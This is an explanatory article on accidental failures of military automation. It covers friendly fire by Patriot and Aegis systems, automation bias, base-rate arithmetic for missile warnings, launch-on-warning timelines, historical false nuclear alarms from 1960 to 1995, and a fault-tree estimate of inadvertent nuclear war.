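# Accidental failures of military AI: friendly fire by autonomous weapons and the danger of automated nuclear launch decisions

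## How automated weapons and warning systems decide, and where errors enter

Accidental failures of military AI occur when an automated weapon or warning system acts on bad data or faulty software and causes or risks harm that its own side did not intend. An air-defence system may shoot down an aircraft from its own side, which is called friendly fire or fratricide. US Patriot batteries shot down two coalition aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A missile-warning system may raise a false alarm by reporting an attack that is not taking place. If a nuclear-armed state believes the alarm, it could retaliate against a country that has not attacked it. In 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported American missile launches that had not happened.

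Many of the machines in that record followed fixed rules and had no AI in today's sense. The United States was already using this kind of automation by the late 1950s, when the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, one of the first computer networks, linked American warning systems to the centres that controlled fighters and anti-aircraft missiles (Cortino and Murphy, 2026, *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*).

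### From sensor to shot

Large and small defences follow much the same sequence: sense, track, classify, recommend, authorise and fire. A Patriot battery, the US Army's ground-based radar with its interceptor missiles, carries out every step. The US Missile Warning Center at Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado carries out only the earlier ones. Its American and Canadian staff combine data from satellites and ground sensors around the clock, according to the official description, U.S. Space Forces – Space's *Missile Warning Center*. The centre is part of the early warning system, the satellites, radars and computers that detect and report missile launches. Early warning is part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, procedures and equipment that carry warnings to leaders and orders to nuclear forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an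 estimate of 250 separate systems in the American NC3 network.

Noise enters at the first step, when sensors collect data. The battery's radar sends out pulses and records the echoes, but rain can also return an echo. The warning satellites watch for the infrared glow of rocket motors, which reflected sunlight can resemble. A pattern produced by the equipment or the surroundings rather than a real target is called a data artifact. A 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, lists the aurora, solar glare and interference as background that operators must distinguish from a launch. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 "Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations"*, quotes its statement that the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated". Hayes warns that the command may have since replaced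 the instruction, but the same physical effects still occur.

Computers then join successive detections into a track, which is a path with a speed and a heading. The battery's software may join echoes from two objects into one track, or keep a track after the object has gone. Sensors send each report to the warning centre over several communication links at once, including a fast one for daily use and a slower one meant to survive an attack, and software at the centre deletes the duplicates. A fault in that software could make one launch look like two.

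The next step is to classify the track. A Patriot's computer or crew does this using location, speed, electronic emissions and the result of an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio signal that friendly aircraft answer with a coded reply, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024). The classification can be wrong even when the measurements are accurate. For example, a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder, like an enemy aircraft, sends no valid reply. In a 1991 manual for Aegis, the ship-borne counterpart of Patriot, the US Navy warned crews that the IFF equipment might be at fault, but still told them to assume an aircraft was an enemy if time was short and no correct reply came. At the warning centre, classification means separating launches whose place and direction threaten the United States or its allies from those that do not.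 A satellite launch can be classified as a threat because of its heading, even when every sensor is working.

The person in charge receives a summary. In the Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the system ranks the threatening tracks for the crew. A tired operator can misread the display, or read it correctly without learning that the "hostile" label is based on a missing reply. Warning crews send their superiors an assessment with a stated level of confidence. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes how decision-support systems then merge the warning with intelligence and other reports into one picture for commanders. Merging removes detail, sometimes including the detail that would have exposed a mistake. During the Cold War, people partly made up for the lost detail by asking questions. The command director at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian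 air-defence command, called sensor sites around the world while the Pentagon opened a conference with the other command posts, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch*.

At the authorisation step, designers and commanders decide how much to leave to people. A human "in the loop" must approve each attack, while a human "on the loop" watches and can stop an attack the machine has begun. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, adds "out of the loop" for a machine that nobody can supervise and stop in time. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. The definition in the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. A Patriot is therefore autonomous in automatic mode, when it fires at whatever meets its settings unless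 somebody halts it, but not in semi-automatic mode, when the crew fires. Army guidance of 2002 made automatic mode the default, citing ballistic missiles, which leave a crew very little time to decide.

A person "in the loop" or "on the loop" may stop a shot, but this helps only if that person checks the machine's output. Automation bias is the tendency to accept that output without checking it enough. Kahn and colleagues divide the resulting errors into omission, where people do nothing because no alert came, and commission, where people follow a wrong instruction. Some of the Patriot crews in 2003 were in semi-automatic mode and confirmed the wrong target themselves. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) expects the bias to be worst in a crisis, when leaders have little time, ambiguous evidence and extreme stress.

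Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a system can do before a person corrects it. A weapon that waits for approval before each shot may fire one shot at a wrong target, whereas an autonomous one could keep firing until its magazine is empty. Other weapons with the same software may make the same mistake on the same day, which thousands of soldiers would hardly ever do. A nuclear launch order cannot be reversed, according to Bruce Blair, an expert on US nuclear command quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024).

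The sequence is the same whether engineers wrote the machine's rules or the machine derived them from data. In rule-based automation, people set the conditions in advance, for example that a track descending at a specified angle and speed counts as a ballistic missile. In machine learning, engineers give a program many examples, often with the right answers attached, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its output fits them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025) traces automation in nuclear operations back decades and treats modern machine learning as a recent addition. An error in a trained model is harder to fix than a bad rule, which an investigator can find, read and rewrite, because the error is spread across many numbers. It may also stay hidden until the model receives data unlike its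 examples, a condition engineers call distribution shift.

### Accident, unauthorised act and mistaken attack

The phrase "accidental nuclear war" covers three kinds of event with different causes and remedies. In an accident, a weapon fires or explodes although nobody ordered it to, perhaps through an electrical fault. In an unauthorised act, someone with access to a weapon uses it without permission. In a deliberate attack based on false information, the proper authority gives a valid order and the crews carry it out correctly, but the belief behind the order is wrong.

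American nuclear forces work under what Cortino and Murphy call the "always/never" requirement. The weapons must always work when the president orders their use, and must never go off by accident or without presidential authority. Locks, codes and authentication procedures serve the "never" half. The president proves his identity with a code, and the launch crews check the message against their own codes. None of these steps tests whether enemy missiles are in the air. A launch ordered in response to a false alarm would satisfy both halves of the requirement, and the risk of such a launch depends far more on warning systems than on locks.

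An air-defence crew can go wrong in the same three ways, though automatic fire makes them harder to tell apart. If a Patriot in automatic mode attacks a friendly aircraft that its software has labelled a missile, it looks like an accident to the crew, because nobody made a decision about that aircraft. Yet the machine operated according to its settings, using false information. The Department of Defense avoids this difficulty by using a broad term, "unintended engagement", for force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. Its list of the causes of failure includes software errors, human mistakes, jamming, decoys and enemy cyber-attack, so an adversary may cause an accident under this definition.

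### Misses, false alarms and base rates

Every detector needs a threshold, the signal strength at which it reports a target. Lowering the threshold makes noise more likely to trigger a false alarm, while raising it makes the detector miss more real targets. Better sensors reduce this trade-off but don't eliminate it, and where to set the threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. Hayes shows that US Strategic Command's instruction sets two standards. For short-range missiles in a theatre of war, it allows more false reports in exchange for speed, since troops who take cover unnecessarily lose little. For a nuclear attack on the United States, it requires warnings to be both timely and unambiguous.

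How much to trust an alarm also depends on the base rate, which is how common real attacks are among everything a system observes. Suppose a warning system catches every real attack but also raises two false alarms a year. If a real attack comes once a century, the crew will see 200 false alarms for every real one, so the odds are 200 to 1 that a given alarm is false.

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer:

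P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) ÷ P(alarm)

If one attack and 200 false alarms are expected in a century, which has about 36,500 days, the chance of an attack on any one day is 1 in 36,500 and the chance of an alarm, true or false, is 201 in 36,500. The system always detects a real attack, so P(alarm | attack), the probability of an alarm given an attack, is 1. Dividing the chance of an attack by the chance of an alarm therefore gives the probability that an alarm is real, which is 1/201, or about half of one per cent. The system is good by ordinary standards, since it correctly stays silent on more than 99 in 100 peaceful days, but nearly all its alarms are false because real attacks are much rarer than its errors.

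Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms, but most alarms can still be false. Suppose engineers cut the invented system's false alarms to one a decade, but it then misses one real attack in ten. If one real attack is expected per century, the system would produce an average of ten false alarms and 0.9 true ones over that time, a ratio of about 11 to 1.

Adding a second sensor helps much more. American practice requires what officials call dual phenomenology, which the Congressional Research Service explains as two independent sources that rely on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar. If the invented system also had a radar that confirmed every real attack and wrongly confirmed one false alarm in a thousand, an average of only 0.2 of the 200 false alarms in a century would pass both tests, against one real attack. The odds that a doubly confirmed alarm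 was genuine would rise to 5 to 1. This gain depends on the two sources being independent. If both reports pass through one faulty computer, the second adds nothing. Radar also helps little if the satellite has seen a real but harmless rocket, because both sensors will correctly report a rocket and the mistake lies in how it is classified.

The base rate is also partly a matter of opinion, because no state has ever been attacked with nuclear missiles and there are no past attacks to count. During a crisis, officers may judge war much more likely than usual. If they expected two attacks a year, the original alarm would be as likely to be real as false, even with the same sensor data. Adjusting for the crisis is reasonable, but it makes officers most likely to believe a false alarm when it would do the most damage.

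The same arithmetic applies to an air-defence battery. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a thousand friendly aircraft fly past for every enemy missile and the software mislabels one friendly aircraft in 200. The crew will see five friendly aircraft marked hostile for each real threat. A battery that performed well on a test range full of targets could therefore be dangerous near its own side's airfields, where most of the traffic is friendly.

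### The minutes under launch on warning

Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles on sensor evidence of an attack, before any warhead has landed. The policy is meant to save missiles in fixed silos from destruction, but it leaves people very little time to check a second sensor or reconsider. US officials usually call the option "launch under attack", and War on the Rocks dates its adoption to 1979. A 1968 history of the US Strategic Air Command, published by the National Security Archive (2019), already favoured a "fire on warning" doctrine as an answer to submarine missiles aimed at the silos.

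According to the Congressional Research Service, a missile launched from a submarine near the US coast could arrive in perhaps 15 minutes, and a long-range missile from Russia in around 30. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) describes what would have to happen in those 30 minutes.

| Minutes after Russian launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | US satellites detect the missile's hot plume |
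| 4 | Warning crews report their first level of confidence: none, medium or high |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and call in advisers |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight and crews confirm the attack |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–17.5 | The president states a choice and proves his identity |
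| 18–20 | The Pentagon transmits the launch order |
| 20–22 | Launch crews check the order and unlock the missiles |
| 22–27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode in the United States |

That leaves the president about seven minutes. Analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service estimate less than ten, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a group that works to reduce nuclear risks, estimates two or three at best. All three estimates are under ten minutes, but they depend on assumptions about how quickly staff can reach the president and how long assessment takes, and no real attack has tested them.

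Radar provides the second, independent piece of evidence, but its data arrive only after the president's briefing has begun. A leader who decided at minute ten would be acting on satellite data alone, while waiting five more minutes could bring the radar evidence, which does the most to distinguish a real attack from a false alarm. A submarine-launched missile that arrived after 15 minutes would land before the launch order went out in Blair's schedule. Blair also thought that stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines off the coast would probably escape detection for their whole flight, so the system could miss a real attack entirely.

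Critics of prompt launch point out that the United States received several false warnings during the Cold War, and that a president who had launched in response to one within the half hour would have started a nuclear war. Without the option, they argue, leaders would have to wait for better information. Defenders reply that the president can already choose to wait, that no president today would read ambiguous data as an all-out attack, and that having a choice between prompt and delayed responses strengthens deterrence. The defenders are right that nothing compels a launch. In Blair's schedule, American submarines begin to fire only after Russian warheads have landed, so much of the retaliatory force does not depend on a quick decision. But that force still needs a command system that works after the first explosions, and leaders who fear losing that system have a reason to hurry. The defenders'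 point about ambiguous data is weaker, because a false alarm may not look ambiguous to the people who receive it.

### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

Researchers who study industrial disasters have long disagreed about whether better engineering and training can remove such errors. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that in some systems accidents are "normal", meaning that they are rare but certain to happen if the system runs long enough. He meant systems that are complex, so that parts affect one another in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so that a failure spreads before anyone can step in.

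The textbook case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in 1979, which Scharre retells from Perrow's account. A leaking seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve in their line closed, and a repair tag covered the indicator light that would have shown this. A pressure-release valve then stuck open, and its indicator failed too. Within 13 seconds, several automatic safety devices had acted, but none had fixed the cause. Operators found the closed valve after eight minutes and the stuck-open one after two hours and twenty minutes.

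Missile warning has both of Perrow's properties, complexity and tight coupling. Cortino and Murphy describe American NC3 as a patchwork that grew over decades, in which investment in backups increased both resilience and complexity, a combination central to Perrow's argument. The duplicate communication paths at the warning centre protect against a lost message, but they also require software to delete duplicates, and that software can fail. How tightly the system is coupled depends on policy. A state that plans to ride out an attack before answering has time to find a fault, while launch on warning cuts that time to minutes.

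The rival view, high-reliability theory, grew out of research on aircraft carriers, where crews handle dangerous machinery at speed with fewer disasters than Perrow's argument might suggest. It holds that an organisation can keep a hazardous system safe through constant training, overlapping checks and a habit of reporting small errors before they combine. Kahn and colleagues offer a partial test, because the US Army and Navy ran similar machines differently. The Army favoured automatic operation of Patriot and drilled its crews by rote, while the Navy assigned several qualified sailors to identify each Aegis track and taught them to distrust the equipment. These differences in organisation clearly changed how people erred but did not prevent lethal mistakes in either service. However, two systems and a handful of incidents are too few to settle the argument.

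The nuclear record is even harder to interpret because no false alarm has led to a launch. Advocates of high reliability theory can credit the people and procedures that caught each error. Followers of Perrow can answer that a few decades is a short time in which to judge the risk of an event that would be catastrophic if it happened even once.

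## False warnings of missile attack, 1960–1995

### The radar and the moon, October 1960

The United States put the first radar of its Ballistic Missile Early Warning System at Thule, Greenland, beneath the Arctic route Soviet missiles would take. On 5 October 1960, soon after it entered service, the radar indicated that dozens of missiles were heading for North America. Officials later worked out that it had detected the moon rising over Norway, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*.

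The echoes were real, but the computer miscalculated the distance to their source. Radar measures distance by timing how long a pulse takes to return. A pulse takes about 2.6 seconds to travel to the moon and back, and by then a warning radar has sent out many more. The computer probably matched the late echoes to more recent pulses, which would have made the moon appear to be only a few thousand kilometres away.

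Accounts differ on how far the alarm went. Gulf News, citing the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group that works on nuclear risk, reports that NORAD went to its highest alert level. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which draws on a formerly secret official history, records only that people quickly recognised the report as false. They had no second kind of sensor to check it against, because the United States did not deploy infrared warning satellites until about a decade later. They had to judge whether an attack was plausible, and many accounts add that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the time.

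### Seven conferences a day

By 1979, NORAD's computers were combining data from satellites and radars and sending the results to three other command posts. These were Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and its alternate in Maryland. When officers saw a possible launch, the four posts held a missile display conference by telephone. If the threat still looked possible, a threat assessment conference brought in senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started precautions to protect aircraft and command posts. The last step was a missile attack conference, which included the president.

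Two senators, Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, counted these conferences over 18 months.

| Conference | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

The total comes to about seven conferences a day. Every routine conference followed either a real physical event or a change in the sensors. The satellites compared each heat source with the signatures of earlier Soviet launches. NORAD kept them sensitive enough not to miss a launch, so they also reported many things that were not missiles. The count excludes false messages that the computers and communications equipment generated themselves. NORAD officials guessed that these occurred two or three times a year, but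 had kept no records of them before June 1980.

Two of the four threat assessment conferences concerned real objects. In October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon tracked an old rocket body falling out of orbit and reported it as a submarine-launched missile. In March 1980, Soviet forces fired four missiles in training near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan. The computer estimated that one of them might land in an area that included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, according to *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980). Officers ended that conference after five minutes, once they knew the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. Faults in NORAD's own equipment caused the other two.

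### A test attack on the live screens, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, warning screens showed a mass Soviet attack, which the National Security Archive puts at 1,400 missiles. NORAD was testing its 427M computers with software that simulated such an attack, and the simulation appeared on the live warning display. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong training tape. The archive's 2012 briefing calls this a distortion, because NORAD never found out how the simulation had reached the live display and could not reproduce the error. NORAD's commander did not know whether a person, the computer or both had been at fault.

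The system automatically passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. The crew at Cheyenne Mountain could not tell at once that it was false. In a memorandum included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), the defence secretary, Harold Brown, told President Jimmy Carter that SAC and the Pentagon received some data straight from the sensors as well as NORAD's processed version, and that their officers noticed within a minute that the two did not match. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles in flight, but the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected none. A threat assessment conference judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm.

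Ten fighters took off, as did the plane from which a president would command a nuclear war, without the president on board. Sources disagree about whether nuclear forces went on higher alert. Brown told Carter that their alert level had not been raised. Gulf News repeats a New York Times report of a low-level alert at missile bases, while Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, says bombers and missiles went on full alert. Brown's account deserves more weight because he wrote it within two weeks and had access to the commanders, although he also wanted to reassure the president.

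The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, learned of the alarm and wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The United States replied that his message was inaccurate and unacceptable. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, thought the reply needlessly insulting. He told colleagues that such alerts were not rare and that there was a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me".

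NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for tests, but its superiors had refused for lack of money. After the alarm, it got a $16 million test centre away from the mountain, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO.

### A failed chip, June 1980

NORAD continuously sent a message to the other command posts to check that its lines to them were working. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In the early summer of 1980, a 46-cent chip failed in the device that assembled these messages and began replacing some of the zeros with 2s. The errors were random, so different command posts received different numbers. NORAD's own screen got its data by another route and stayed correct, and the staff there could not see what they were sending to the other command posts.

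The fault first appeared on 28 May, when SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and the alternate command centre's screen showed 9,000. Nobody raised an alert. At about 2.25 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles, then 200 missiles 18 seconds later. Within about two minutes, the duty controller had ordered the bomber and tanker crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. NORAD reported no launches, SAC's screen cleared, and the crews shut the engines down but stayed aboard.

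Brown's next memorandum to Carter, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), lists the readings that followed. Six minutes after the first false reading, SAC's screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Six minutes later, the Pentagon's screen began to show 200 submarine-launched missiles, and soon afterwards 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed.

Officers at all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and the posts disagreed with one another. The Pentagon's duty officer still raised the alarm to a threat assessment conference at 2.49. Hart and Goldwater describe this as a way to end the incident and make sure everybody knew there was no threat. Pavel Podvig, an analyst of Russian nuclear forces who reconstructed the night from declassified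 papers, considers that too generous. He notes in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) that NORAD had already given an all-clear at 2.28 and called the data false at 2.40. The conference also caused the Pacific Command's airborne command post to take off. SAC ended its alert 33 minutes after the first reading.

Podvig thinks that the officers followed their checklists over the evidence. They kept acting on a display of random numbers even though they could see that the satellites and radars had detected no attack. He suspects that an assessment produced by AI would be even harder to dismiss, because calling NORAD would not resolve the doubt if the people there could not explain the assessment either.

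A story about Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, probably dates from this night too. His military assistant, William Odom, woke him at three in the morning to report about 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning the president when a third call told him that other warning systems had detected nothing. The archive's 2012 briefing, following the memoirs of the former CIA director Robert Gates, dates the calls to November 1979, while Kimball dates them to 3 June 1980. June seems more likely because the numbers look more like those on SAC's screen that night.

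On 6 June, NORAD ran its computers in the same arrangement as on 3 June to reproduce the fault and find its source. The fault recurred, and SAC's screen showed 2,000 missiles. A software check added after the earlier alarm failed to catch the error, and SAC's crews started their engines again. NORAD immediately said that it had no confidence in the displays, but SAC stayed on alert for 17 minutes.

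Investigators blamed the chip, but Podvig points out that extra 2s cannot explain the 9,000 missiles reported on 28 May or the 6 shown on the Pentagon's screen on 6 June. Brown also told Carter that the suspect circuit had not failed again in tests. NORAD nevertheless changed the line-check message, whose resemblance to a warning had made a small fault look like an attack. It also gave its staff a screen showing what they were sending out. Under most conditions, SAC's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's data with the sensors' data before alerting the crews.

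### Petrov and the Oko satellites, September 1983

The Soviet Union's Oko warning satellites entered service in late 1982, before they were fully ready, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel, spent most of his time improving their software and also stood regular watches at their command centre. He was in charge there shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2001) describes this as a tense time, when the United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe and NATO was preparing an exercise that rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons. Three weeks earlier, Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner.

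The system first reported one American missile, then more, up to a total of five (Sweeney, *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*, 2022). A siren sounded and a red screen lit up with the word "launch". "I just sat there for a few seconds," Petrov remembered (Intel Today, *On This Day — Stanislav Petrov Saves the World from Nuclear War*, 2025). The usual explanation is that sunlight reflected off high clouds at an angle that made it look like the glow of rocket motors to the satellite.

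Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. He had learned to expect an American attack with hundreds of missiles, not five, and he did not trust the new satellites. Ground radar, which was more reliable but could detect missiles only minutes later, showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today.

Popular accounts say that he prevented a nuclear war. Podvig agrees that Petrov made the right call but doubts the rest. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and the computer sent its alarm up the chain of command automatically. At least three higher command posts, ending with the General Staff, would have assessed it before anyone acted. The Soviet Union also planned to absorb an attack before replying, whereas the United States had an option to launch on warning. In Podvig's view, the most that Soviet leaders would have done on a satellite alarm was to send a preliminary command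 that made their forces ready. They would have fired only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. (Perimeter, the semi-automatic system that the Soviet Union was building in those years, served the same aim of retaliating after an attack.)

Blair was more pessimistic, believing that leaders who had been told missiles were coming and had a couple of minutes to decide would have retaliated. Podvig's argument is better supported because it relies on how the Soviet forces worked rather than on a guess about frightened leaders, but procedures can't show what people would have done. Podvig grants that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the alarm.

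### A research rocket off Norway, January 1995

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a large rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. Russian radar detected it correctly, but its size and path resembled those of the Trident missiles carried by American submarines. By the usual account, Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the message never reached the radar crews.

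This alarm went further up the chain of command than any of the American ones, reaching President Boris Yeltsin. He said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, the device through which a Russian leader consults his commanders and authorises a launch. The alarm ended after several minutes, when it became clear that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in the *Appendix and Supplement* to a study of nuclear risk, treat the event as the equivalent of an American missile attack conference, the only such case they know of in either country. *New Paper*, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's announcement of the study, cites 1995 as a time when war had come close. There are good reasons to doubt that. A nuclear war would be unlikely to begin with one rocket, and if Russia still planned to wait for explosions before firing, as Podvig says the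 Soviet Union did, opening the briefcase was several steps short of a launch. However, Russian planners did fear that an attack might begin with a single missile meant to blind their radars. Historians also have no Russian papers on 1995 to compare with Brown's memoranda, so much of the story depends on what Yeltsin chose to say.

### Why two kinds of sensor must agree

Dual phenomenology, the American rule that satellite and radar data must agree, catches errors that only one of the two systems can make. Sunlight on a cloud can cause a false warning from an infrared satellite, but it produces no radar echo. Radar can also give a false warning when it picks up the moon, which has no hot exhaust for a satellite to detect.

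Suppose that two kinds of sensor each give a false report on one occasion in 100. If their errors are independent, both will give false reports together on 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, occasions. If every error comes from a fault that affects both sensors, they will give false reports together once in 100 occasions, and checking one against the other will provide no protection. If only a tenth of each sensor's errors come from a shared cause, that cause alone will produce a double false report about once in 1,000 occasions, ten times as often as if all the errors were independent.

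NORAD's computer was a shared cause of this kind, because a simulated attack that enters the system after the sensor data have arrived can look like data from both satellites and radars. In 1979 and 1980, officers caught the error because SAC and the Pentagon also had direct lines from some sensors that bypassed the computer. Those lines carried only satellite data and reports from the radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles. All the other radars, including Thule, reported only to NORAD, so the other command posts had much less data with which to check NORAD's figures for an attack by land-based missiles.

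The Soviet alarm of 1983 came from one kind of sensor. Checking it against radar worked as intended, because radar did not confirm the alarm. In 1995 a second sensor would have helped less, because the rocket was real and only its purpose was in doubt.

The American requirement became easier to satisfy in a crisis. Barrett and colleagues quote Blair's description of NORAD's rule, which gave equal weight to satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, meaning general evidence that an enemy was preparing to attack. Any two of the three justified high confidence. In a crisis the intelligence would already point to war, so one sensor's false alarm could be enough. NORAD also feared sabotage, so during a crisis it would have counted the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack.

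### Sagan and the case that the system worked

Brown concluded in 1979 that "the systems worked as designed". Hart and Goldwater judged the alarms of 1980 similarly, finding that the equipment had produced false information, that people had recognised it as false, and that the United States had never been close to nuclear war. They even defended the order to start the bombers' engines as a small precaution that the crews could reverse and that left many decisions to be made before any attack. They could also point out that no missile attack conference had ever met.

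In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan treated the alarms as normal accidents in Perrow's sense and argued that safeguards can themselves cause a failure. Three of the alarms support this argument. The November 1979 alarm came from a test of the warning computers, and the alarm on 3 June 1980 came from a message meant to show that the lines were working. On 6 June, the search for the fault set off another alert.

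According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, Sagan also thought luck played a part. American officers might have launched the bombers if a false alarm had coincided with Soviet missile tests, or if relations had been worse. This is speculation, but Hart and Goldwater's list of incidents makes it less far-fetched. The Soviet training launch that seemed to threaten Alaska and Oregon took place less than three months before the chip failed. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* attributes some of the early scepticism in 1979 to low US–Soviet tension at the time.

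Sagan also complained that officials learned too little because they blamed a cheap chip or a careless individual when the design was at fault. Brown's memoranda partly support this. In 1979, he assured Carter that new rules had eliminated the possibility of another such incident. That was true of test software, but within seven months a different fault displayed false attacks on the same screens. Brown then wrote that the incidents "weaken further my confidence in the computer system" and warned Carter to expect more false alerts from unrelated faults, though he continued to trust the people who read the screens.

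Hart and Goldwater noticed a drawback to that trust. People who have seen many false alarms may be slow to believe a real one, and an enemy could exploit this by feeding false data into the system just before attacking. The senators wondered whether the controllers, who had handled bad data so well, could have recognised a real attack that began that way.

GAO, Congress's auditor, was harsher than the senators. It reported in 1981 that the false messages had "nearly caused an international crisis", and testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The records of 1979 and 1980 give no sign that a launch was near, and neither phrase means that one was. The records show that the people who caught the errors relied on direct lines to the sensors, which were part of the design, and, in 1979, on relatively calm relations with Moscow, which nobody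 at NORAD controlled. GAO also found in 1985 that false reports had continued after the repairs.

### Estimating the risk with a fault tree

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) models how a false alarm could lead to an American or Russian nuclear launch. It uses a fault tree, a diagram also used to assess nuclear power plants, which starts from a disaster and works back through the failures that could combine to produce it. In the main branch, war follows if a false alarm leads to a threat assessment conference, officers escalate that to a missile attack conference, and leaders decide to launch. Other branches show alternative routes to war, including a nuclear terrorist attack that looks like a strike by the other state and, during a crisis, a lesser alarm that nobody explains in time.

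The model treats false alarms as independent events that occur at a steady average rate. If an event happens *x* times a year on average, the chance of at least one in *t* years is 1 − e^(−*xt*). To find the rate of inadvertent war, the model multiplies the rate of each type of alarm by the probabilities of the steps that must follow it, then adds the results.

Time matters most in the branch for unexplained alarms. If officers need *y* minutes on average to resolve an alarm and leaders must decide within *w* minutes, the chance that the alarm is still unresolved at the deadline is e^(−*w*/*y*). With a typical *y* of 3.5 minutes and a *w* of 15 minutes, only about 1 alarm in 70 is still unresolved. For a missile from a submarine close to the coast, the model's most likely value for *w* is usually about zero, so practically every alarm is unresolved at the deadline.

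Most of the inputs are ranges because nobody knows the true values. A computer draws values from those ranges 10,000 times and records the spread of results.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a US–Russian crisis each year | Most likely 2%, at most 6% | One crisis like Cuba in 50 years, or three at most |
| Length of a crisis | 13–30 days | The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 |
| Missile display conferences a year | 43–255 | US records, 1977–1983 |
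| Threat assessment conferences a year | 0 or 2 | US records, 1977–1983 |
| Chance of launch after a serious false alarm, calm period | One-third on average | One case, Norway in 1995 |
| Chance of launch after a serious false alarm, crisis | Anything from 0 to 100% | No cases |

The annual probability of inadvertent war in the model averages 2 per cent, with a median of 0.9 per cent and a 90 per cent range of 0.02 to 7 per cent. Barrett and colleagues also ran a version in which leaders never believe an alarm in calm times. In that version, the average is 1 per cent and the median is 0.3 per cent.

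The assumed chance that leaders would launch has a particularly large effect on the model's results. For events that have never happened, the model uses a standard formula from Bayesian statistics. It starts by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then adjusts for the *n* occasions on which the event could have happened and did not, which gives an average estimate of 1/(*n* + 2). This is one-half with no cases and one-third with the single case of 1995. The model therefore assumes that leaders who receive a serious false alarm in peacetime will start a nuclear war one time in three, mainly because there has been only one such alarm. Ten harmless alarms would have lowered the figure to one in twelve.

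The calm-period estimate is proportional to the assumed chance of launch, which averages one-third. If the true chance were 1 in 100, that part of the risk would be about 33 times smaller. Podvig's account of Soviet planning suggests a lower chance, because a state that waits for explosions does not launch on a false alarm. Barrett and colleagues assume instead that Russia, like the United States, may fire before any warhead lands. They acknowledge the debate and try to account for it with a wide range of launch probabilities, but an average of one-third still gives a lot of weight to a launch.

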